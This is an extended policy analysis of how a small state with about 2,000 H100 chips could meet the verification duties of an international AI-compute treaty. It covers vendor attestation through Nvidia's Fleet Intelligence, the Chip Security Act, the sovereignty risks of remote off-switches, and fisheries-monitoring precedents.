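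Chips with hardware keys could make these inspections more reliable. An officer could have a technician switch on a server, send the chips a challenge to sign, and compare their identities with the vendor's record. This would catch a shipment with a false serial number. But someone must first select the crate and have the power to hold it, possibly for several days, even if the owner objects.

The treaty body's engineers could lead an investigation into missing chips or a suspicious training run, but they would depend on local officials for search warrants, interviews and access to phone and bank records. Those officials would also have to decide how much evidence to share abroad. If the missing chips belonged to a company with connections in the ministry, local investigators might need protection from their own government, which neither the chips nor a model law could provide.

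Punishment is even harder to delegate. An off-switch could stop a prohibited run by disabling the chips, but it might cut off innocent tenants, and the director who organised the run could rent chips elsewhere the next day. Fining him, seizing his company's servers or sending him to prison requires a court. The court would need admissible evidence, so someone would have to explain why a signed report was reliable and let the defence challenge it.

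### A country with few chips

Much of this work is smaller in a country with very few chips. Twenty H100s fit in three servers, which one person could inspect in a morning. If one university owned them all, there would be only one owner to question and probably no cloud customers to trace.

How much work remains depends heavily on the agreement's thresholds. Koopmanschap and Barten list the thresholds in four proposals: the MIRI draft by Scher and colleagues, and 2025 proposals by Ananthi Al Ramiah and colleagues, Andrea Miotti and colleagues, and Anthony Aguirre. The table applies them to the example state, assuming each H100 performs 10¹⁵ operations a second.

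| Proposal | Smallest cluster regulated | Sites covered in the example state | Training runs banned | Time the 1,200 cloud chips would need |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 16 H100s | All three | Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Under 10 days |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | No size given | Unclear | Above 10²⁵ FLOP | About 3 months |
| Miotti and colleagues | About 100 H100s | All three | Above 10²⁷ FLOP | About 26 years |
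| Aguirre | About 1,000 H100s | Cloud facility only | Above 10²⁷ FLOP | About 26 years |

Under Aguirre's limits, the telecoms company and the university would not be covered, and officials would have to search only for hidden clusters of around 1,000 chips or more. A cluster of that size draws about a megawatt, so a small country's electricity company could probably find it. Even all 2,000 of the state's chips together would need about 16 years to break the ban. The cloud company could still reach 10²⁵ FLOP in about three months, which would require a licence under both Aguirre's proposal and that of Miotti and colleagues. The state would therefore need a licensing office, though it might handle only a few applications a year.

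The MIRI draft gives much less relief. A state with 20 H100s in one cluster is above the draft's limit and must make the same kinds of declaration as a state with 20,000. It also needs the same statute, a court that can apply it, and an official who can acknowledge a complaint within 36 hours. The state must appoint that official before the first complaint arrives, even though none may come for years.

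A short list of declared chips also doesn't make the search for hidden ones much easier. A government that declares no chips is asking other members to believe that no building in the country contains any. How much work it takes to check that claim depends on the number of warehouses, telephone exchanges and large electricity customers. A poor country usually has fewer of these than a rich one, but it still has some to check even if it declares no chips.

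The amount of customs work depends more on a country's trade than on its domestic computing. A country with no data centres and a busy free port may handle more AI chips in a month than the example state owns. Chips in transit are switched off, so location software would rarely find a working one there, but the country would still need trained officers and good shipping records.

Nobody has worked out what this would cost. For the example state under the MIRI draft, a plausible guess is five or six permanent officials: two to maintain the register and take turns answering complaints, a lawyer, and two or three customs officers with special training. The electricity company, the bank supervisor, and the ordinary police and courts would do some of the work. The first inventory would need more people, perhaps a visiting team for several months. Most governments could manage this, provided they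 can pass the law and keep the trained staff.

A state with 20 chips could more cheaply sell four of them, or place the cluster in another member's monitored data centre and let the university use it over the internet. Either way, the draft's rules would no longer require the state to declare its known chips at home, but its customs officers would still have to watch for new shipments.

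## Dependence on chip vendors

A state that relies on its chips for monitoring depends on the chip vendor for much of that work. The example state's vendor is Nvidia, which already runs Fleet Intelligence, a service for monitoring the chips' identity, condition and location. A treaty could probably build on a service like this, but it would have to address how much of it the vendor controls.

### Who holds what

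Fleet Intelligence checks that nobody has altered a chip's firmware or configuration. As NVIDIA describes it, the check has four steps:

1. A small program on the server, called the agent, asks the chip for measurements of its firmware and settings.
2. The chip signs them with a key whose certificate leads back to Nvidia's root of trust, the master key that vouches for every genuine Nvidia chip.
3. The agent sends the signed measurements to an Nvidia service, which compares them with reference values that Nvidia produces each time it builds new firmware.
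4. The service returns a pass or a fail, and the result appears on the operator's dashboard.

Nvidia has published the agent's code, so outsiders can read it. They have to trust Nvidia for everything after the first step, because Nvidia put the key in the chip, wrote the firmware, chose the reference values and runs the service that compares them. According to Reuters, Nvidia also runs the servers that time a chip's replies to estimate its location.

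The vendor also decides which chips to support. The H100 has the hardware for attestation, but Fleet Intelligence offers it only on two later generations, Blackwell and Vera Rubin. The example state's 2,000 H100s could report their temperature and power use, but the service would not confirm that their firmware was genuine. Someone could build a separate checker for them, but it would still need Nvidia's certificates and reference values.

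Nvidia has less control over its sales records because it often doesn't know who ends up with a chip. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026 that smuggled chips came "from our customers' customers' customer" (The Korea Times, *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing*, 2026).

### From optional tool to requirement

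When Nvidia announced the software in December 2025, it described it as an optional maintenance tool. Customers would install it themselves, and it would send readings to a portal hosted by Nvidia, where they could spot overheating, wasted power and failing parts. The company didn't mention smuggling in the announcement, although Reuters had reported the day before that the software could estimate which country a chip was in. Nvidia released the tool for free to all its data-centre customers in May 2026.

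Bloomberg reported on 6 November 2026 that Nvidia required new cloud partners in South-east Asia to enrol in chip tracking, according to Exame's *Nvidia exige rastreamento de chips para novos parceiros no Sudeste Asiático* (2026). Official partners get Nvidia's public endorsement and preferred access to its chips, as Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* explains, so few cloud companies would want to refuse. Enrolment was still optional for everyone else, and Nvidia had not said whether existing partners would have to join.

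On 30 November Nvidia announced that it would require Fleet Intelligence for all "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in selling AI computing) outside the United States. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* notes that Nvidia has not disclosed how it will enforce this or what happens to a company that refuses. Three days after the announcement, Nvidia's CEO, Jensen Huang, cited the requirement in his opening statement to a Senate committee. He added that no company could stop smuggling on its own, according to KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026).

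Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence tool went from optional to compulsory for a whole class of customers in under a year, without needing a legislative vote. A treaty body would welcome that speed. Customers are also likely to comply if monitoring helps them get chips. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) quotes Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at a reseller with a hub in Malaysia, who called the new US export rules "another hurdle" but said his company would adopt the software if promising to do so helped it get approval.

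### What an auditor would receive

Fleet Intelligence records how busy each chip is, its power use, temperature, errors and software versions, and the health of its memory and connections. Rahman and Tajdari used similar readings to recognise training, but Nvidia offers the service for maintenance, and it does not classify what customers run.

A machine's location in this system could come from the operator's own label or from a timing measurement. In Nvidia's *Fleet Intelligence User Guide*, a newly enrolled machine starts as "Unassigned", and the operator then puts it in a group such as a data centre, a state or a country. The timing method that Nvidia described to Reuters would give evidence independent of the operator, so an auditor would need to know which of the two a report relied on.

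Nvidia says customers will use the tool in audits to verify the identity and location of their products for the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). The tool's software agent sends its readings to Nvidia's cloud service, and the operator sees them on a dashboard. But according to Tom's Hardware, Nvidia does not automatically receive location data from every customer that uses the software.

The operator can download the inventory as a spreadsheet file and could easily edit it before handing it to inspectors. The operator also decides how long the service keeps data (365 days by default) and can mute alerts for the whole fleet. These settings are sensible for a maintenance tool, but under a treaty the operator may be the suspect. Inspectors would therefore need to take their copy directly from the service and control the settings themselves.

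Even so, signed reports would improve on visual inspection alone. Exame reports that US prosecutors allege one smuggling ring used replica servers to fool inspectors. A replica can look convincing, but it lacks the key needed to answer a challenge.

### Half a per cent of the world's chips

Nvidia says Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs (graphics processing units, the type of AI chip it makes). That is roughly 0.5% of the 20.2 million frontier AI chips in Epoch AI's estimate.

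The two counts may use different units. Nvidia has sometimes counted a Blackwell package as two GPUs because it contains two large pieces of silicon. If it did so here and all the monitored chips were Blackwells, the share would be about 0.25%. World totals are often given in H100-equivalents, which measure computing power. If this total is too, 100,000 Blackwells would count as roughly 250,000 H100s and the share would be about 1.2%. In each case, nearly all the world's AI chips are outside the system.

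The new requirement will raise the number, but it applies only to neoclouds. In the example state, it would cover the cloud company's 1,200 chips if Nvidia classes the company as a neocloud, but not the 800 chips at the telecoms company and the university.

### When the vendor makes a mistake or walks away

A vendor's mistake affects every chip that relies on that vendor, whereas an inspector who misreads a serial number causes trouble in only one building. If Nvidia published a wrong reference value with a firmware update, every chip that installed the update would fail its next check, even if nobody had tampered with it. The example state might then have to answer a complaint within days, and only Nvidia would know why the chips had failed. It would be worse if Nvidia approved firmware with a flaw that let owners falsify readings, because chips everywhere would then pass while reporting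 false data.

Anyone who stole Nvidia's firmware-signing key could write firmware that its chips would accept as genuine. Nvidia could issue a new key for later products, but chips already sold check signatures with a key built into their hardware, so Nvidia might be unable to replace it.

A vendor can also stop supplying a country. In November 2026, after the new BIS rule, Nvidia reportedly told server makers to stop shipping its AI chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia stops AI GPU shipments to Southeast Asia*, citing the Financial Times, says it was unclear whether the halt was temporary. One cloud executive complained that nobody knew how to apply for the necessary licence. Banks stopped providing about $500 million of credit to Aolani, a Singaporean cloud company.

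That halt affected new servers, but installed chips could keep working. If Nvidia also stopped supplying a country with firmware fixes and reference values, the country's chips would slowly become impossible to verify. MIRI's draft treaty requires members to switch off hardware when the available methods cannot show what it is doing. A state could therefore lose the use of its chips because a foreign company stopped supporting them, even if nobody in the country had broken a rule.

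A vendor's bankruptcy, or an ordinary decision to stop supporting an old product, would have much the same effect. The example state would be more exposed to the end of support than a richer owner, since it would probably keep its H100s longer. Nvidia would also profit from ending support if the state bought its replacement chips from Nvidia.

The vendor can change its terms in smaller ways too. Fleet Intelligence is free now, but Nvidia could start charging for it. Tom's Hardware relays reports that Nvidia has also removed half of the Asian companies from its list of pre-approved buyers and allows cloud providers to sell no more than 49% of their computing to customers in China. A government might agree with these rules, but it has no formal say in them.

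A treaty could reduce several of these risks by requiring vendors to deposit their public keys, reference values and firmware source code with the Technical Body. If a vendor later failed or withdrew, the body could keep checking existing firmware, but it could not issue a security fix because the chips would reject any firmware without the vendor's signature.

### Selling chips and looking for smugglers

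A vendor has a financial reason not to find smuggled chips. If Nvidia discovers that a customer is diverting chips, it loses that customer and gives politicians a reason to tighten the rules for its other customers. Outsiders may therefore learn little about diversion, as in the case of Nvidia's dealings with Megaspeed, a Singaporean company under investigation for chip diversion. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

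Huang told senators that he learned in 2024 of a US government investigation into Megaspeed. According to WKYU's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026), Nvidia later learned that Megaspeed didn't want it to look into some of the chips in Megaspeed's data centres, and in June 2025 it put the company on a list of customers it would not sell to. Huang nevertheless told Bloomberg in November 2025 that Nvidia had found "no diversion" of its chips to China, according to Engadget's *6 key takeaways from Jensen Huang's Senate Banking Committee testimony*. In autumn 2026 he said that Nvidia had studied all of Megaspeed's deployments and "counted every one" of the chips.

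At the December hearing he conceded that smugglers had taken computers containing Nvidia chips into China. He said that Nvidia still had no proof against Megaspeed, was still investigating, and was learning about possible affiliates from the press. He also acknowledged a past affair with a Megaspeed executive, but the conflict between selling and monitoring would exist even without the affair.

Huang maintains that his earlier statements were truthful. They may have been, in the sense that a company can honestly report finding no diversion if its customer keeps it away from the chips. Nvidia deserves some credit for cutting off Megaspeed, which C4ADS, a non-profit research group, has linked to $4.6 billion of hardware purchases. But Huang did not speak publicly about Nvidia's concerns until almost 18 months after the company stopped selling to Megaspeed, and a treaty body would need to hear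 about a blocked inspection within days.

Huang gave the fuller account when he had to testify under oath, while the Justice Department was sending Nvidia subpoenas. The example state cannot subpoena an American company or compel its executives to testify, and a treaty body could do so only if the United States agreed. It would help if chipmakers had to report their suspicions. The Chip Security Act would require location checks and make chipmakers notify the US government if they suspected that advanced chips had reached prohibited users, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*. A treaty could require chipmakers to give the Technical Body the same notice and penalize them for failing to do so.

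Governments also depend on the vendor to learn what its chips can do. Congressman Bill Foster said Nvidia representatives told him that chip tracking was feasible but never put it in writing, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

### Monitoring in place of a licence

Gamereactor's *U.S legislation to force foreign investment when purchasing AI chips*, summarising a Reuters report, describes a rule the US government was considering in March 2026. Buyers of 200,000 chips or more would have had to invest in American AI data centres or give security guarantees, and admit US export-control officers to their sites. Even orders of fewer than 1,000 chips might have needed a licence, which the buyer could avoid only if the manufacturer monitored how the chips were used and disabled any means of linking them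 into a cluster.

The ban on linking matters because, at the speed assumed in MIRI's draft, 1,000 H100s working together would reach the prohibited 10²⁴ FLOP in under 12 days, while one alone would need about 32 years. But the ban would also remove much of the chips' value. A university that bought 200 chips to train models could not use them together, and a cloud company could not rent out even an ordinary eight-chip server as a single machine. Somebody would also have to prevent a buyer from placing two orders of 600 chips under different names.

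This arrangement comes closest to what a low-capacity state would want from a treaty, but the importing state was not a party to it. The buyer would not have had to file an application, BIS would not have had to review one, and Nvidia would have done the monitoring. The importing government would have had the same laws, customs officers and records as before.

The proposal was not final in March, and the rule BIS issued in November bases its exemption on American ownership instead. The rule gives no automatic credit for monitoring. A promise to install Fleet Intelligence might still help applications that BIS decides case by case, as Rudometkin hopes.

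### Ways to need the vendor less

One remedy is to publish the design. Nvidia has already made the agent open source, so customers can see what it collects. If Nvidia also published the firmware's source code, a treaty body could build the firmware, calculate its hash and compare that with what the chips report, without relying on Nvidia's list of reference values. Nvidia would probably object to giving competitors its code, but it could let inspectors read the code in a closed room. Neither approach would reveal a flaw hidden in the silicon.

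The Technical Body could also run its own landmark servers and attestation service alongside Nvidia's, and the United States and China could each run an attestation service too. This would expose a faulty or dishonest service but not a stolen root key, because all the services would accept signatures from the same key.

New chips could spread control further by accepting firmware only if at least m of n signatories approve it. A backdoor would then need m dishonest signatories, and blocking an update would take n − m + 1 refusals. If three of five signatories had to approve, both numbers would be three. If all five had to approve, a backdoor would need everyone's consent, but any one signatory could hold up an urgent security fix. A country with no seat among the signatories would have to rely on their having different interests.

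An international body could use its own keys to add a second endorsement to each of the example state's H100s, though it couldn't replace Nvidia's root key in them. During the first inventory, an inspector would send every chip a challenge, match the reply to the serial number on the circuit board, and sign a certificate linking the chip to its key. The body could then recognise the chips even if Nvidia closed its service or changed its records. Its staff could do the same for new chips at the factory, where they could also count how many were made.

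ICANN, the non-profit that coordinates internet addresses, offers a precedent for guarding such a key. It keeps the master key for the domain-name system at two secure sites. Each site has seven credential-holders from different countries, and at least three of them normally have to attend before anyone can use the key there. Both sites are in the United States, which China might not accept for an AI treaty. An endorsement also proves only which chip sent a report. If the vendor had kept copies of the chips' private keys, or had written firmware that reports false numbers, the body would be endorsing chips whose reports can't be trusted.

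Equipment outside the chip avoids that problem. The network device specified by Cankaya and colleagues records what enters and leaves a data centre, and the power probes tested by Gargiulo and Kulp measure the chip's electricity use directly. Neither needs the chip vendor's keys. The parties do need to trust the manufacturer of these devices, but several firms could build them, and inspectors could take a few apart for much less than it costs to open AI chips. The drawback for the example state is still the work on site.

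The second attestation service and the deposit of reference values would be the cheapest first steps, because they need no new hardware and no extra staff in the example state. They protect the state against a vendor that fails or withdraws, but the coalition would have to send people and equipment to guard against a vendor that deceives.

### Chips made in China

Fleet Intelligence works only on Nvidia's chips. A state that bought Huawei's chips would need a separate scheme that relied on trusting a Chinese company. The United States and China, the two governments on MIRI's Executive Council, already distrust each other's hardware. Reuters reports that China's cybersecurity regulator has summoned Nvidia to answer questions about possible backdoors. The United States would be unlikely to show more trust in a report signed with Huawei's key.

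A common format would at least let one service read reports from both makers. Each company would keep its own root key, and the Technical Body would publish the matching public keys. The International Civil Aviation Organization runs a similar directory for electronic passports, which border officers use to check that a foreign government issued the document. Border officers generally accept that government's word on who its citizens are, but the United States would not accept a Chinese company's word on what Chinese chips had been doing. A shared format would therefore not make the reports credible.

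Endorsing keys at the factory would require China to admit the body's staff to its chip plants, but tracking new chips would require that anyway. Aarne and Petrie suggest a two-processor design. With one security processor from each bloc, it could also work on chips from either country, but Huawei and Nvidia would both have to build it into future products.

External equipment is therefore the most practical way to cover Chinese chips that are already installed. A network device can hash traffic whichever company made the chips. Power probes would need more preparation, because Gargiulo and Kulp tested theirs on a single Nvidia H200, and a Huawei chip may draw power in different patterns. If the example state's telecoms company replaced its H100s with Huawei chips, the coalition could keep the same device at the edge of the building but would have to keep sending someone to look after it.

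## Sovereignty: who sees the reports and who can switch chips off

If an international body ran its own attestation service, the example state would depend less on Nvidia, but it still would not be in charge. The body and the governments behind it could hold three separate powers over the state's 2,000 chips: to see where the chips are and what they do, to judge whether the rules allow it, and to disable chips when they think the rules have been broken.

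### Why an off-switch is different

If an official abroad sees that the cloud company's chips were busy last weekend, the company may lose some privacy, but its chips keep running. Even if the official decides that the work broke the rules, the chips stop only if someone in the country acts. The state can dispute the decision, or ignore it and accept the consequences.

An off-switch, a mechanism that lets someone other than the operator disable a chip, removes that step. If the tax office and two hospitals rent from the cloud company, a decision made abroad overnight could stop their systems before anyone in the capital had read it. The switch would also give its holder leverage in unrelated disputes, such as one over tariffs, even if nobody used it. A hacker who obtained the right keys could do as much damage as a government.

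Monitoring does less harm at first than disabling chips, but it can leak trade secrets, and that harm can last longer because no one can undo a leak the way they can re-enable a chip.

Engineers can, to some extent, separate the ability to monitor chips from the ability to disable them. In a location check, the chip only signs a number, and nothing in the exchange can stop the chip from running. A probe clamped around a power cable can't stop it either. But a device that hashes a data centre's network traffic could cut the connection, because the traffic passes through it.

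Firmware updates weaken the separation between judging chips and disabling them. Nvidia signs the H100's firmware, so a later version could add an off-switch. The owner could refuse to install it, but attestation would then show an old version, and the international body could remove that version from its approved list. If the rules require the owner to shut down unapproved chips, the body can use the list to disable chips that have no off-switch.

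Offline licensing by design combines the power to see reports with the power to switch chips off, since a chip slows almost to a halt unless somebody renews its licence. Nobody has to send a command, as they would with an ordinary off-switch, so a backlog at the licensing office could have the same effect as a decision to disable the chips.

### Remote deactivation in MIRI's draft

Article VII of the draft by Scher and colleagues lists methods the Coalition Technical Body may use to verify what chips do. One is remote deactivation, which would let the Executive Council disable chips "if compliance cannot be verified". The Council wouldn't have to find a violation first. A broken cable or a vendor that stopped supporting the H100 could leave an honest state unable to prove it had complied.

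Members must already switch off hardware they cannot verify, and inspectors can confirm in person that the machines stay off. Remote deactivation therefore adds little when a government cooperates, and would mainly be useful against one that refuses or stalls.

The Council acts only by consensus, which gives some protection to a state that is on good terms with either the United States or China. But the clause doesn't say who turns the chips back on. If that also requires consensus, either member alone could keep the chips off. The Council may also delegate powers to the Technical Body and keep only a veto, in which case a state would need a friendly Council member to stop a shutdown in time.

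The Council may invite some other members of its choice to take part in its debates. Article VII does not entitle the example state to a warning or a hearing before the Council disables the state's chips.

The draft also concentrates access to information and the power to judge security risks. The Technical Body must share information about declared training runs with the United States and China, although its staff get only supervised access to training data and inspectors may not take data away. If the Technical Body's Director-General sees a security risk, he can change the limits on training runs and cluster size immediately, for up to 30 days, without the Council's prior approval. A cluster of 12 H100s that is legal without being declared could therefore need declaring the next day.

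Scher and colleagues expect robust on-chip mechanisms, including remote control, to need two to five more years of development. They hope that fitting them to existing chips would then take one or two years. The example state could join before its H100s had an off-switch, but the list of methods it agreed to would include one.

### The Chip Security Act

American law may bring foreign monitoring to a country's chips before a treaty does. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. A July draft of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025) would give the Commerce Secretary a year to require location verification for export-controlled AI chips before they are exported, re-exported or transferred within a foreign country. If the example state's telecoms company sold its newly imported chips to the university, the sale could come under an American rule.

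Ways to comply include a timed reply to a landmark server, on-site audits and certificates from an American company that keeps control of the chips. Licence holders would have to tell BIS promptly if they had credible information that a chip was in the wrong place, had reached a different user or had been tampered with.

The draft also lets the Commerce Secretary keep a record of each chip's location and current user, and require exporters to supply the details. This record would be much like the registry the example state lacks, but the US government would hold it, and the draft gives the importing government no right to a copy.

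The July text of the bill provides only that nothing in the act directs the Secretary to require an off-switch (also called a kill switch) or geofencing, which would stop a chip from working outside an approved area. This is weaker than the prohibition CSIS describes, which covers features that could disable a chip without due process. The revision also appears to delete an instruction to study ways of altering illegally acquired chips, though it keeps a broader study of other methods.

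The House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced the Chip Security Act on 26 March 2026, according to its *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026). Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling* reports that the approved version kept the location checks, the duty to report diversion and the study of further safeguards.

Supporters then tried to attach the chip bill to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual law that sets US defence policy. In July, a press report reposted in the Office of Senator Jim Banks' *Tech* (2026) said a package of amendments to the Senate's defence bill would include the chip bill. The House passed its own defence bill on 22 July by 219 votes to 206, while the Senate was still deadlocked over whether to begin debate, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to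 Senate*.

The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reports that the Senate's version of the defense bill contained the Chip Security Act by 11 November. The Trump administration had discussed the chip measures with lawmakers but had not endorsed them. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) adds that revised wording was circulating and that House leaders of both parties wanted chip restrictions in the final bill. On 3 December Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, backed the measures for the first time, according to a Politico report quoted in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026).

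Congress was still considering the measures that day. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, estimated a chance of up to 65% that at least a couple of them would pass (Marketplace, *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales*, 2026). His estimate covered the bills as a group, so the chance for the Chip Security Act alone could differ.

### One exporter's rule and a shared rule

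Importing chips under the Chip Security Act would not make a country party to an agreement. Congress could tighten the Act's requirements without the country's consent, and chips that stayed in the United States would be exempt. A treaty would need the country's signature and would put American and Chinese data centres under the same limits.

| | Chip Security Act (July 2025 draft) | MIRI's draft agreement |
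|---|---|---|
| Who sees the data | US Commerce Department | Technical Body, the United States and China |
| Who judges | US Commerce Department | Technical Body, subject to either Council member's veto |
| Who can disable chips | The act creates no such power | Executive Council, by consensus |
| Whose chips it covers | Chips exported under US controls | All members' larger clusters |
| How a state can refuse | Buy chips outside US controls | Stay out or withdraw |

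International law treats the decision to accept a treaty as a use of sovereignty. In 1923 the Permanent Court of International Justice ruled on Germany's refusal to let the *Wimbledon*, a steamship carrying munitions for Poland, into the Kiel Canal. Germany had agreed in the Treaty of Versailles to open the canal, and the court rejected the argument that a state gives up its sovereignty by making such a promise.

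But Germany signed that treaty under threat of invasion, and the example state might likewise sign MIRI's draft mainly because of superpower pressure or the threat of sanctions. The state would still gain something from signing, because its chips would depend on two rival governments agreeing rather than on one government's export policy, and both rivals would have accepted inspectors themselves.

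But the rules might not apply equally. The draft allows foreign inspectors less physical access to facilities that matter to national security. An American military data centre would probably qualify for reduced access more easily than a commercial one in the example state. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that different treatment could hurt the agreement if members thought it unfair.

### How China, Nvidia and Malaysia have reacted

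China objected before any such law existed. In July 2025 its cybersecurity regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged "backdoor security risks" in the H20, a chip Nvidia designed for the Chinese market. According to CSIS, the regulator cited claims from American experts that the chips could reveal users' locations or let someone disable them remotely. The Trump administration had reversed a restriction on H20 sales weeks before.

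Nvidia denied that its chips had back doors, and days later said that they "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors", according to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Opposes Potential 'Kill Switch' Feature in Exported Chips*. It compared a kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the parking brake. Nvidia has a commercial reason to take this position, because it wants to sell chips to customers who fear American control. But its engineering argument is sound, because a way to disable chips remotely also gives attackers a way in.

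The argument applies less to location checks, because software that reports a chip's location need not be able to stop the chip. Nvidia distinguished a built-in switch from optional software that the user controls, such as a service for finding a lost phone. But it has since made its own tracking software compulsory for some foreign cloud companies.

A government can want the information that monitoring produces and still reject the terms attached to it. Malaysia, for example, asked Washington for a list of its chip importers while objecting to other US conditions.

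### Whether buyers would go elsewhere

CSIS argues that controls built into American chips would push governments and companies in Asia, the Middle East and parts of Europe towards other suppliers. It thinks chipmakers in France, Germany, the Netherlands and Israel could benefit because their products would seem more neutral. China could cite the controls when telling non-aligned countries that American supply chains are not neutral.

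CSIS cites European decisions about fighter jets as evidence. Spain, Portugal and Switzerland have cancelled or reconsidered purchases of the American F-35, partly because they worried that the US could control the jets through their software. Rising costs and a wish for independence also played a part, so it is uncertain how much the software mattered. CSIS also cites the Clipper chip, a US government project of the 1990s that would have given the government access to encryption keys in consumer devices. Foreign companies responded by advertising the privacy of their alternatives.

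A former congressman gives another precedent in Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026). In 1998 he voted to put commercial communications satellites under the same export rules as missiles. Foreign manufacturers then built satellites without American parts and advertised them as free of those rules. He adds that Huawei shipped 572,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2026, up from more than 300,000 a year earlier. This growth is weak evidence that tracking would drive away buyers in other countries, because it happened in China, where the United States restricts sales.

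Buyers would also find AI chips harder to replace than satellites. TSMC makes nearly all advanced AI chips, whoever designs them. The July draft lets the Commerce Secretary extend US controls to foreign-made AI chips through a foreign direct product rule, which covers goods made abroad with American technology. A small country that wanted to avoid American tracking might therefore have to turn to Huawei. If extending the controls failed and foreign competition undermined the act, the Secretary could waive its requirements.

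CSIS's argument is much weaker against a treaty that includes China. Huawei's chips would then come under the same rules as Nvidia's, so a member could not escape those rules by switching suppliers.

### What a state with no inspectors has to lose

The example state's government starts with no records of its AI chips. If a treaty gave it a copy of the chips' reports, it would have more control over its territory, even though foreigners could also read them.

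Without automatic reports, other members would want more inspectors. Foreign officials who enter a private building at a day's notice, photograph its layout and question its staff may learn more than they would from a chip's timed reply. Scher and colleagues expect better on-chip controls to allow more uses of AI chips with fewer inspections.

The state might also get no chips at all if it refused monitoring. The US Commerce Department can block exports of advanced chips without consulting Congress, according to a Reuters report in The Standard, and MIRI's draft makes refusal the default for non-members. One hope behind the Chip Security Act is that tracking will let more countries receive larger shipments with less delay. The July text requires annual reports with any recommendations for loosening controls, but it does not guarantee chips to any country.

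This case is persuasive for the power to see reports, but less so for the power to switch chips off. Even a government with no specialists can shut down a data hall by sending police and having the electricity cut, and today nobody abroad can shut one down by remote command. An off-switch would give foreigners a power that the state already has. Its defenders can reply that the draft also allows sabotage and military strikes in extreme cases, and that a state would rather lose the use of its chips for a month than lose the building.

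### National safeguards

The simplest protection would be for the state to keep its own copy of all the data. Each report could go to the state and the Technical Body at the same time, signed so that any alteration could be detected and numbered in sequence so that a missing report would be noticed. Nine readings a second from each of 2,000 chips come to about 6 gigabytes a day at four bytes a reading, so a year's data would fit on one hard drive. An official who received a complaint could then start with the same evidence as the accuser.

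The copy could also help a government spy on its own citizens. Scher and colleagues concede that monitoring training runs could serve authoritarian ends. An opposition newspaper that rents chips would have reason to worry if the ministry could see its usage. The national office could store the hardware readings without customers' names and be required to get a court order before obtaining the names from the cloud company.

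The state could also run its own landmark server. CSIS estimates that a worldwide network of 100 to 500 servers would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year, or about $25,000 per server. If a chip replied quickly to a server in the capital, the state could use that to answer a claim that the chip had gone abroad. Other members might suspect the state of tampering with the server's clock, so the Technical Body would need to seal the server or put its own beside it.

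Joint consent is the most important protection against an off-switch, and the hardest to design. If chips obeyed a shutdown order only when both the Council and the host state had signed it, the state could protect a cheating company by refusing to sign. A compromise would require signatures from the Council and either the host state or an independent panel. This would prevent the Council from acting alone without letting the state block an order that the panel supported.

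A hearing would take time, and the cloud company's chips could far exceed the approval threshold in a weekend. The Technical Body could limit the damage by slowing the connections between servers. With 2025 methods, training needs much faster connections than answering requests does, so hospitals could keep using finished models that fit on one server. A single eight-chip server would need two weeks to reach 10²² FLOP and about four years to reach 10²⁴.

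Every shutdown order should also expire after a fixed period unless the Council renews it. Neither Council member could then keep the chips off by refusing to agree. New chips could have the consent rule and a trusted clock built into their circuits. On existing H100s, the rule would depend on firmware that Nvidia can replace by signing a new version, without anyone else's approval.

The example state could also ask to join without remote deactivation, since Article VII lists remote deactivation as an option. The state has only three sites, so an official could switch off the power at each one within a day while inspectors watched. The coalition would lose the ability to switch off chips against the government's will, but the government would need hardly any extra staff.

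A right to leave protects the state only if it can afford to leave. MIRI's draft makes a departing member hand over or disable its clusters, so the example state would lose hardware that cost about $60 million. This rule prevents a state from collecting chips as a member and using them freely after leaving, but the coalition could also prevent that by buying the chips at their current value. Article VI would not by itself stop the state's companies from renting monitored chips in member countries after the state leaves, although Scher and colleagues suggest that the coalition could ban that too.

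## How other treaties monitor on behalf of states with little capacity

A landmark server and a national copy of the chips' reports would protect the example state, but they would give its few officials more work. Several small states could share it. Pacific island countries have monitored fishing boats together since the 1990s, and two nuclear treaties reduce the burden on small governments in other ways.

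### Fishing boats in the Pacific

The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea makes a coastal state responsible for marine resources up to 200 nautical miles (370 km) from its shore. For a small island state, that area of ocean can be hundreds of times larger than its land. Foreign fleets pay to catch tuna there. The Pacific Islands Forum Fisheries Agency (FFA) has 17 members, most of them small island states. Tuna provides most government revenue for many members, according to FFA's monitoring strategy for 2024–2029.

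The members therefore have a strong reason to look for unlicensed boats, but few could afford a monitoring centre of their own. They began considering satellite tracking in the mid-to-late 1980s, according to *The FFA Member Countries' Vessel Monitoring System (FFA VMS)* (Richards, 1999). The European Union had a programme to fund the research but cancelled it in 1996. The FFA then developed a system with help from Australia and New Zealand.

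To get the licence it needs to fish in a member's waters, a foreign boat must carry an FFA-approved transmitter. The transmitter sends the boat's position by satellite to a receiving station on land. Fisheries officials in every member country can follow the boat's position, speed and direction through a system at the agency's headquarters in Solomon Islands, according to FFA's *Vessel Monitoring System & Vessel Register*. Many of the small island members use this as their national monitoring system.

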